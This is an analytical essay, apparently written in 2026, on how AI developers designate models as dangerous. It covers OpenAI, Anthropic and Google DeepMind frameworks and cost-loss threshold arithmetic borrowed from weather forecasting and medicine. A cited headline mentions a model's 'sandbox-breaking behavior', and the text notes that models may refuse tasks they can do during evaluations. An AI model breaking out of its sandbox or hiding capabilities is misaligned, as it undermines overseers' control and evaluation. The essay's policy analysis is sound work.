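# Low-cost safeguards and the evidence needed to designate an AI model as dangerous

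## What it means to designate a model as dangerous

In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which the company's own rules require extra protection against misuse. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. It chose that level because it could not rule the possibility out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

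A developer or regulator designates a model as dangerous when it decides to treat the model as having a dangerous capability, which triggers predetermined safeguards. If those safeguards impose little burden, are easy to withdraw and are proportionate to the danger, designating a harmless model by mistake does little harm, while leaving a dangerous one unprotected could do a great deal. A developer may therefore designate a model early, on weaker evidence than it would need to keep the model off the market. This conclusion depends on how much burden the safeguards actually impose and how much harm they prevent.

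### From a test to an obligation

A developer begins with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work with viruses. It compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards. It then decides whether to treat the model as having reached that level. If it does, the required safeguards apply.

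The frameworks are policies that AI companies write for themselves. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets the critical level at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for that. Its testers run "early warning evaluations", in which they try to give the model the tools and computing power that outsiders would probably add. The company also sets an alert threshold for models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Reaching the alert threshold does not amount to designation, but it requires the company to look more closely and draw up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level, that plan may amount to revising the alert threshold. For a model that has reached the critical level, an internal governance body must find the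 remaining risk acceptable before an external release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as an if-then rule: if an indicator of risk passes one value, an indicator of protection must pass another. Few companies write rules this specific. The researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, so outsiders can't predict what a designation will lead to. The scores measure what the frameworks say rather than what companies do, and they predate the 2026 versions of several frameworks.

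So far, the law relies on these same documents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues considered it unclear what would count as a violation. Under both the California law and New York's RAISE Act, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

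### The names of the tiers

Each of the three leading developers uses its own terms. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company briefly defines them in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was coming, but OpenAI was still using the old terms on November 5, when it rated a model called GPT-6 Cyber "Critical".

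Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists version 3.3 as the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). It explains its two weapons thresholds in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner (2026) sets out the threshold for automated research in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

| Developer and framework | Tier | Meaning |
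|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm |
| OpenAI | Critical | Could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | CB-1 | Could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Could replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires |
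| Anthropic | AI R&D threshold | Could stand in for all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked Capability Level | Poses a risk of significant harm, short of severe |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Poses a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards |

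In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "critical" for different levels of harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High level. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. A model can still be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI assesses what a model can do, while Google DeepMind assesses how much additional harm to expect.

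Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the category, and the company has logged no change restoring it since then. It still runs strong cyber safeguards on its Fable models, so a company can apply safeguards without formally designating a model as dangerous. The term "ASL-3", found in older coverage of Anthropic, referred to a standard of protection rather than a model's ability.

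### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means showing that a model has it, and ruling it out means showing that the model lacks it. Tests often establish neither. If a developer then designates the model as dangerous because it cannot rule the capability out, this is called a precautionary designation.

Capability tests are easier than real-world tasks. OpenAI's most realistic hacking exercise takes place on an emulated network with no defenders and less clutter than a real one. The company therefore regards success on all three of its cyber benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High designation. By that logic, the tests can clear a model that fails one of them but cannot prove that a model is dangerous.

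A finding that a model is not dangerous is also uncertain, since a poor result may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than it puts into assessing it, and says that its tests must therefore be conservative. A model may also refuse to answer a question that it could have answered. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology.

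Some thresholds concern things that no single test can measure. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. On November 9 of that year, it wrote that its newest model did not meet the current research threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing that Zinner quotes, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in existing ones.

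The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had calculated from Anthropic's unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

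In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi concludes more bluntly that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then relies on intuition. He agrees with the company that its newest model falls short of CB-2, but objects that outsiders do not know what result would have changed the verdict. The objection seems right, and it matters because "not ruled in" tells readers little when nobody has said what evidence would rule a model in.

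More evidence can move a model from one category to another, sometimes quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI ruled the capability in. *Path to Astra* explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had begun to act before it reached that conclusion. By August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening safeguards during training.

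### Two errors and what they cost

A developer deciding under this kind of uncertainty can make two kinds of error. It can miss a dangerous capability and release the model without the protection it needs. Most of the harm then falls on the victims of any attack that follows, who had no say in the decision. The developer can also make a mistaken designation, which means designating a model as dangerous when it lacks the dangerous capability. It then pays for unnecessary safeguards, and legitimate users have to put up with them.

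Safeguards can place a substantial burden on users. Anthropic's Fable models block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to another model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable had no dangerous ability in biology, this restriction would burden researchers for no benefit.

How much a mistaken designation costs depends almost entirely on which measures it triggers. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

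- **Monitoring:** the developer watches for signs of misuse while the service runs as before.
- **Blocking:** a classifier, a separate model or probe that reads requests and answers, stops a defined class of content.
- **Weight security:** the developer guards the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft and tampering.
- **Identity checks:** users prove who they are, and sometimes what they want the model for, before they get access.
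- **Staged access:** selected users get the model or capability first, and others follow as evidence and safeguards improve.
- **Withholding:** nobody outside the company gets the model.

Developers often combine safeguards with restricted access. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong classifiers and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to organisations that apply. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access to follow over some weeks. A developer can also go further than withholding a model and delay the training of a new one. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported in November 2026 that the company had put off its next large training run by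 at least six weeks as a precaution, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

The choice among these measures depends on four quantities: the probability p that the model has the capability, the expected harm L if it does and nobody adds protection, the share e of that harm that a given measure prevents, and the measure's cost C, which includes the burden on legitimate users as well as the developer's bills. Testing changes p but not C, which the developer and users bear whether or not the model has the capability. Monitoring may prevent only part of the harm, but it costs much less than withholding the model, so a value of p that would justify monitoring may be far too low to justify withholding. Monitoring still adds overhead, which Constantin put at about 20% of compute for OpenAI's new monitoring.

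L is the hardest of the four to estimate. Anterola and colleagues build it up by type of attack. For each type, they multiply the expected number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they present their other inputs as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. An argument that only requires L to be large is therefore easier to support than one that requires a precise value.

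### Mistaken designations and false alarms

A mistaken designation is an error about a model and differs from a false alarm, in which a safeguard flags or blocks a legitimate request, such as a vaccine researcher's question about a virus. False alarms would happen even if every designation were correct, because they also occur on models that really are dangerous. If a model lacks the dangerous capability, blocking a real criminal's request achieves little, however accurate the classifier.

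Correcting a mistaken designation takes better evidence about the model, whereas a better classifier reduces false alarms without changing the designation. Help Net Security reported that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer in biology. The company described the safeguards as equally robust and still judged the model to be short of CB-2.

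A company's published false-positive rate can understate how much legitimate work its classifier blocks. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts as false positives only those uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This leaves out the benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a safety margin, which are still false alarms for the user. Anthropic chose a similar margin for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 2026).

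## How the cost of a safeguard sets the evidence needed to use it

A developer that does not know whether a model has a dangerous capability still has to decide how to release it. Releasing it unprotected carries an expected harm of p × L, the probability of the capability times the harm if it is present. A measure that prevents a share e of that harm leaves p × (1 − e) × L, and it adds its own cost, C. The measure is worth using when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs:

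p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the action threshold, the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost:

p* = C / (e × L)

The minimum probability p that a model is dangerous needed to justify a measure depends on the measure, so the evidence needed for a designation depends on what the designation will trigger. If two measures prevent the same share of the harm and one costs a hundredth as much as the other, the cheaper one is worth using at a hundredth of the probability.

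A variant of the rule counts the cost only when the designation is mistaken. Everything that happens in a true case goes into a single figure, B, the net benefit of acting when the model really is dangerous. Acting then gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it pays when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C. That gives

p* = C / (C + B)

If the measure costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous, B equals eL − C and the two formulas give the same threshold. If it costs nothing when the model is dangerous, B equals eL and the threshold is slightly lower, though the difference is negligible for a low-cost measure.

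In both versions, p covers only whether the model has the capability. The chance that somebody tries to misuse it and succeeds belongs in L, where Anterola and colleagues put it. They also scale L by the form of release, using 1 for a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for published weights. A sceptic who lowers p because few criminals would bother counts that doubt twice if L already allows for it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the same mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent.

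### Origins in forecasting and medicine

A farmer or a road authority can pay C to protect against bad weather, or risk losing L. If the protection is complete, it pays to act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If the protection prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold is C/(eL). Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule gives the lowest expense over a long series of such decisions.

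The few studies that measured the ratio of a safeguard's cost to the loss it prevents found low values. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. So an orchard owner should protect the trees when the chance of damaging weather is 5%, even though the protection will usually prove unnecessary.

Richardson also compared a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead with a probability forecast. The yes/no forecast had no value for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2, those with the cheapest protection relative to their losses. The probability forecast helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act. A finding that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold has the same weakness as the yes/no forecast. Whoever issues it has already chosen how probable it must be that the model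 has reached the threshold, and that choice can't suit both a safeguard that costs almost nothing and one that takes a product off the market.

In medicine, the idea dates from a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer about treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi set out its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient has one particular illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment carries a risk for everybody who receives it. The doctor should treat when the probability of illness exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a later form of the threshold, C/(eL), where C here is the harm of treatment, e is its efficacy, and L is the harm of the untreated disease.

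*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) then added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and bases the decision to treat on the result.

Doctors have not widely adopted the model. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have looked implausibly far from the probabilities at which doctors treat. One explanation they consider is that people do not weigh probabilities and outcomes as the theory requires, and another is that the original model left out patients' own values. The precedent is therefore better evidence for the arithmetic than for institutions following it.

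### Two measures compared

The numbers in this example and its variations below are illustrative. Let L be 1,000, in the same unit as C. Withholding the model costs 100, mainly because users lose its benefits, and prevents 95% of the harm. Some harm remains because, for example, somebody might steal the model. A classifier costs 1 and prevents 60% of the harm.

Compared with doing nothing, withholding the model is worth its cost when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 100/950, or 10.5%. The classifier is worth its cost when p exceeds 1/600, or 0.17%. A developer who is 99% sure that the model is harmless would therefore still be right to run the classifier.

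Once the classifier is available, though, the relevant alternative to withholding is using the classifier, not doing nothing. Withholding costs 99 more than the classifier and prevents a further 35% of the harm, which is worth 350 if the capability is present. The extra cost is justified only when p exceeds 99/350, or about 28%.

Carter describes the general method for choosing among several levels of protection, which is to calculate the expected cost of each and choose the lowest. The table shows the total expected cost of each level at three probabilities, with the part due to harm in brackets.

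| Probability of the capability | No measure | Classifier | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 (50) | 21 (20) | 102.5 (2.5) |
| 20% | 200 (200) | 81 (80) | 110 (10) |
| 40% | 400 (400) | 161 (160) | 120 (20) |

If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a developer without a classifier would release it unprotected, because withholding it would cost more than the harm prevented. Adding the classifier cuts expected harm from 50 to 20. If the chance is 20%, a developer without a classifier would withhold the model. With the classifier, the best choice is to release it, which lowers the total expected cost from 110 to 81 but raises expected harm from 10 to 80.

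A low-cost safeguard reduces the evidence needed for the first response but increases the evidence needed for the strongest one. Anyone who accepts the formula as a reason to designate early must also accept it as a reason to wait for more evidence before using the strongest response. Whether low-cost safeguards reduce harm overall depends on how many models fall into the range affected by each change. In this example, one model at 20% adds 70 to the expected harm and one at 5% removes 30, so at least three models at 5% are needed to offset one at 20%.

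The total also doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. The developer and its users save 99 when the model is released with a classifier, while the additional 70 of expected harm falls on people who may never have used it. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight in their formula for patients who value the harms of treatment and disease differently, and a regulator could similarly weight harm to victims. If that harm counts double, withholding the model is better than releasing it with a classifier once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 99/700, or about 14%, so withholding is again the better choice at 20%.

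The example ignores that a developer can later withdraw a classifier if better evidence shows the model isn't dangerous, so the developer needs less evidence to switch it on. The example also treats C as a single known number, although the real cost of a safeguard includes much more than the price of running it.

### A classifier that works less well than expected

If attackers find a way around the classifier, so that it prevents 6% of the harm rather than 60%, the threshold for using it rises tenfold, from 0.17% to 1.7%. Withholding the model then adds 89 percentage points of protection rather than 35, so the threshold for choosing it over the classifier falls from 28% to about 11% (99/890).

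These two changes differ greatly in importance. A developer that adds the classifier to a model it would have released anyway makes the right decision at any probability above 1.7%, even if it has overestimated e by a factor of ten. Below 1.7%, it wastes at most 1. With the same overestimate, a developer that relies on the classifier instead of withholding the model can make a serious mistake anywhere between 11% and 28%. At 20%, it expects a total cost of 81 but faces 189, when withholding would have cost 110.

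At that probability, using the classifier is better than withholding the model only if it prevents more than about 46% of the harm. A developer that wants to release a model it would otherwise have withheld therefore needs good evidence about its safeguards as well as about the model. Rough evidence is enough to justify simply adding a classifier.

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to include the chance that a treatment fails. This raises the probability of illness needed to justify treatment, in some applications substantially. Felder and Mayrhofer suggest that this could explain why doctors wait for more certainty than the original model advises. In their model, a failed treatment leaves the patient worse off than no treatment,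 whereas a failed classifier usually just wastes its cost. The parallel is therefore closest where the classifier has replaced a stronger safeguard.

### When p is unknown or disputed

Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed, and correct their probabilities if it rained more often than they predicted. Richardson's result that C/L is the best threshold assumes reliable forecasts, meaning that events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. Nobody has a similar record of forecasts and outcomes for dangerous capabilities in AI models, because each new model differs from the last and the events that matter most are rare or have never happened.

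Probably the most serious objection to the formula is that the probabilities it relies on may be too uncertain to compare with a threshold. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should not rely only on ranking AI risks by likelihood and impact, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced systems will arrive and because abilities can emerge abruptly. They also argue that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) raises a related problem with a rule that calls for low-cost precautions once an AI system's probability of sentience is high enough. He argues that if the margin of error stretches across the threshold, nobody can be confident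 of applying the rule correctly.

The formula does not require an exact p, only a judgment about which side of the threshold p lies on, and a low threshold makes that easier to settle. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 1% and another at 40%. On the example's numbers, both should want the classifier, and they differ only about withholding. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, Pauker and Kassirer held that a doctor can use their model even without exact values, and varying the inputs shows how far the conclusion depends on them. McClelland's objection is also stronger for consciousness, which he thinks may resist measurement indefinitely, than for a cyber capability, where a hacking exercise can at least narrow the range.

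But the answer doesn't settle every disagreement. An expert who puts p at one in 10,000 has no reason to accept even the classifier, and people are poor at telling one in 10,000 from one in 100. Developers base precautionary designations on the phrase "cannot rule out", which covers both probabilities. The phrase justifies a measure only if it means that p is above that measure's threshold, so a developer that uses it should say roughly what probability it means.

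A low threshold also makes a capability harder to rule out. Suppose a developer puts p at 10% before running a test that a harmless model always fails and a dangerous model fails one time in twenty, perhaps because the testers did not draw out its full ability. If the model fails, p drops to about 0.55%, which is far too low to justify withholding the model but still three times the classifier's threshold. The model would have to fail a second, independent test of the same quality to bring p below that threshold, to 0.03%. A developer can therefore reasonably say that a capability is "not ruled out" even after the model has done badly on a good test, provided that the safeguard in question is low-cost.

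In the example, at p = 20%, the developer should turn on the classifier without waiting for test results and focus its testing on whether to withhold the model. A perfect test would be worth only 0.8 for deciding whether to run the classifier, because the most it could save is the cost of running the classifier on a harmless model. If the developer can also withhold the model, a perfect test would be worth 51, because the developer could then withhold a dangerous model and release a harmless one without restrictions.

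Some economists consider doubt about a probability separately from the probability itself. People often dislike bets whose odds they do not know, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, found that this aversion makes doctors more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is in doubt, because treatment narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes, but less inclined to treat when the treatment's effects are in doubt. For AI, an unknown p would favour acting early, and an unknown e would favour the measure whose effects are better understood, which will often be withholding.

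A regulator may not be entitled to this kind of caution. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) reports an argument by Fleurbaey that public bodies should not let their own anxiety about uncertainty shape their decisions. On that view, a regulator should average the plausible probabilities and apply the ordinary threshold. The average easily meets the threshold for a low-cost safeguard. A 10% chance that the pessimist's estimate of 40% is right contributes 4 percentage points by itself, well over twenty times the classifier's threshold.

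One could also ignore probabilities and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the example, that loss is 1,000 without protection, 401 with the classifier and 150 with withholding. One would then choose withholding even if p were one in a million, which is hard to accept as a general policy for releasing software.

Carter examined a milder form of caution, which assumes the least favourable probabilities within a forecast's margin of error. Using forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, he calculated that ordinary averaging would have cost aviation users 10.3% of the losses that protection could prevent, while the cautious rule would have cost them 11.2%. Caution about uncertain probabilities added fairly little cost in this case, but the forecasts were already good and bad weather at an airport was a familiar event.

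Mengesha and colleagues propose other rules that need no probabilities, such as preferring measures that help in many futures and rarely backfire. In their pilot, most of the rules ranked government capabilities in nearly the same order, but the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by their own judgement, and they make only modest claims for the ranking. If this agreement held up, it would support taking low-cost, widely useful precautions before anyone has settled the value of p, but it would not help decide when a developer should withhold a model.

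### Very large harms

Because L is in the denominator, a large enough L makes almost any probability sufficient. If L is a million rather than 1,000, the classifier is worth using at a probability of 0.00017%, or about one in 600,000. A critic could reasonably object that a rule with so low a threshold no longer depends on evidence.

A larger L also makes withholding the model easier to justify, which adds to the difficulty for advocates of low-cost safeguards. With L at a million, withholding beats the classifier once p exceeds 0.028%. An appeal to an enormous catastrophe therefore becomes an argument for withholding the model, or for never training it. Whatever L is, the probability above which withholding is the better choice is about 170 times the probability at which the classifier becomes worthwhile. Low-cost safeguards are the best response only between those two probabilities, so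 their advocates need an estimate of L that is large but limited.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some floor. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks that it judges less likely than once in 100,000 years, as well as emerging risks more than two years away. They object that these limits exclude the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI poses. A floor stops tiny probabilities from determining policy, but it makes the decision depend on the disputed estimate of p again. It seems better to apply the floor only to expensive measures. Little is lost if a developer runs a classifier to guard against a far-fetched scenario, provided the classifier really is cheap.

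### Risk aversion and tolerable risk

The formula treats a certain loss of 100 as being as bad as a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Many people would pay more than 100 to avoid that risk. Richardson notes that these risk-averse users protect themselves at lower probabilities than the cost-loss ratio suggests. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, conclude the same for medicine, where risk aversion lowers the threshold for treating because an effective treatment prevents the worst outcome.

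In the example, risk aversion strengthens the case for the classifier, but also for withholding. If a loss twice as large counts as four times as bad, withholding becomes better than the classifier at a probability of about 7% instead of 28%. The classifier is still the right first response, but over a much narrower range of probabilities.

A tolerable-risk rule limits the harm that may remain, regardless of cost. The Seoul commitments, which the leading AI companies have adopted, take this approach. Under them, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies should say when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. Suppose the limit on expected harm in the example is 50. The developer may then release the model unprotected up to a probability of 5%, and with the classifier up to 12.5%. Above 12.5%, it has to withhold the model.

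This rule is stricter than the cost formula at 20%, because the classifier would still leave an expected harm of 80. At 3% it is more lenient, because it requires nothing even though a classifier that costs 1 would prevent an expected harm of 18. A regulator could combine the two by enforcing the limit first and then requiring any further measure that is worth its cost. In the example, the regulator would still require the classifier from 0.17%, but could accept it as a substitute for withholding only up to 12.5%, less than half the probability that the cost formula allows.

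## Why a measure that can be withdrawn needs less evidence

A developer that expects better evidence within a few months can wait for it before adding a safeguard. The basic formula ignores this option. Whether the developer should wait depends largely on whether it could remove the safeguard later.

### Option value

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knew how much people would value it undeveloped. The owner can preserve the land now and build on it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If more information is coming, the owner has a reason to wait even when building looks slightly better on current estimates. The value of keeping the choice open until that information arrives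 is called option value.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

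The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible action and a chance to learn more. It also notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage the policy is meant to prevent. Both problems arise with AI. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, which is a reason to test before publishing. The same reasoning applies before a developer adds a safeguard that it can never remove.

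### A safeguard for 24 months

Suppose a model will be in use for 24 months and, if it is dangerous, will cause harm of 1,000, spread evenly over that time. A safeguard costs 1 a month and prevents 60% of the harm, or 25 a month. Over the model's life it costs 24, much more than the classifier in the earlier example. Tests will show after three months whether the model is dangerous.

If the developer can lift the safeguard at that point, starting now costs 3 more than waiting and prevents an expected harm of 75p. From the fourth month on, the developer runs the safeguard only if the model is dangerous, whether it started now or waited. Starting now is therefore worthwhile when p exceeds 3/75, or 4%.

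If the safeguard must run for all 24 months once started, starting now is worth 600p − 24. Waiting is worth 504p. A developer that waits and finds the model dangerous runs the safeguard for 21 months, preventing harm of 525 at a cost of 21, while one that finds it harmless spends nothing. Starting now is therefore better only when p is above 25%.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule that leads to the same figure. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here, the loss from deferring the safeguard is 75p − 3. The information is worth 21(1 − p), because it saves the developer another 21 months of protecting the model if the model is harmless. The two are equal when p is 25%.

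The basic formula also gives a threshold of 4% for this safeguard (24/600). The threshold stays at 4% because the safeguard can be lifted, which removes the reason to wait that would otherwise raise it to 25%. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reaches the equivalent conclusion that a firm that can reverse an investment only needs to compare current revenue with current costs, and that uncertainty does not affect the timing.

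Some safeguards, such as staged access, are practical only at launch. Admitting users gradually is much easier than taking a model away from people who already use it. If the developer can't wait and add a safeguard later, both thresholds fall.

| | Developer can lift the safeguard | Safeguard must run for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can also start after the tests | 4% | 25% |
| Developer can start only at launch | 0.5% | 4% |

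There is also less reason to wait when the tests take longer, because more of the harm occurs before the results arrive. For a safeguard that the developer can start later but never lift, the threshold falls from 25% with a three-month wait to 14% with six months and 8% with twelve months.

### When to test before acting

So far the tests have been free. If they cost 5, the developer also has to decide whether to run them. In the table, "test first" means releasing the model without the safeguard and adding the safeguard if the tests show that the model is dangerous. The developer can start the safeguard at any time.

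| Probability that the model is dangerous | Developer can lift the safeguard | Safeguard must run for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Neither test nor safeguard | Neither test nor safeguard |
| 1% to 4% | Test first | Test first |
| 4% to 20% | Start now and test | Test first |
| 20% to 76% | Start now and test | Start now without testing |
| Above 76% | Start now without testing | Start now without testing |

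The right-hand column has the same two-threshold structure as Pauker and Kassirer's medical model, whose thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. If a safeguard is permanent, testing first is worth the delay when the chance of sparing a harmless model the safeguard outweighs the harm that a dangerous model could do in the meantime. If the developer can lift the safeguard later, it can often apply the safeguard immediately and test while it runs.

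Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the medical model recommends too little testing because it treats every test as a yes-or-no result with fixed error rates. But many tests produce a score, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the illness was beforehand. Capability evaluations often produce scores too, so testing is probably worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities than the table suggests.

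### What makes a safeguard hard to withdraw

A developer may be free to lift a safeguard and still be unable to recover all its costs. Let K be any cost that it bears if it starts now and the model proves harmless, but would have avoided by waiting. Starting now is then worthwhile when 75p exceeds 3 + (1 − p)K, which gives a threshold of

p* = (3 + K) / (75 + K)

When K is zero, the threshold is 4%, as before. When K is 5, it is 10%, so even a modest cost that the developer can't recover makes a large difference. When K is 21, the cost of running the safeguard for the remaining 21 months, the threshold is 25%.

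Set-up costs are the simplest example of a cost that a developer cannot recover by withdrawing a safeguard. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that most business investment is largely irreversible because a firm cannot get its money back by disinvesting. Likewise, a developer cannot recover the wages it paid engineers to build a classifier for one model. If they have already built the classifier for an earlier model and the developer can reuse it, the set-up cost is small and the developer can act on weaker evidence.

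A temporary safeguard can do harm that lasts much longer than the safeguard itself, because users adapt to it. If it keeps blocking a laboratory's requests, the laboratory may move to a competitor and rebuild its software around the competitor's model, and it may not return when the safeguard is withdrawn. Users who stay may have dropped projects or got used to doing part of their work without the model.

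Lifting a safeguard can also damage a developer's reputation, because critics will blame the company if an attack follows. Few outsiders will notice if it keeps an unnecessary safeguard for another year. Managers may therefore leave the safeguard running even after good tests have cleared the model. If they do so half the time, the expected value of K is 10.5 and the threshold is about 16%. A developer that never lifts its safeguards should use the 25% threshold, even if its policy calls them provisional.

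That higher threshold applies only if waiting would have settled the question. If the tests never settle it, a mistaken designation may keep the safeguard in place for the full 24 months instead of 3. But a developer that waits learns nothing either, so it has no reason to delay, and the threshold goes back to 4%. Inconclusive tests do weaken any assurance to users that the safeguard will be temporary.

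What the developer learns may also depend on what it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Monitoring an AI model can reveal attempts at misuse that a developer without monitoring would miss, which strengthens the case for starting early. But a developer with a safeguard in place may feel less pressure to finish its tests. It could guard against this by setting a date for the decision and saying in advance which results would lead it to lift the safeguard.

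### Early action on weather forecasts

Aid agencies make similar decisions when a forecast points to a flood or drought that may never happen. In a practice called anticipatory action, they agree in advance which forecasts will trigger funding and how they will spend it. By November 2025, the UN's emergency fund, CERF, had committed $124.7 million to 25 of these schemes in 20 countries (CERF, 2025).

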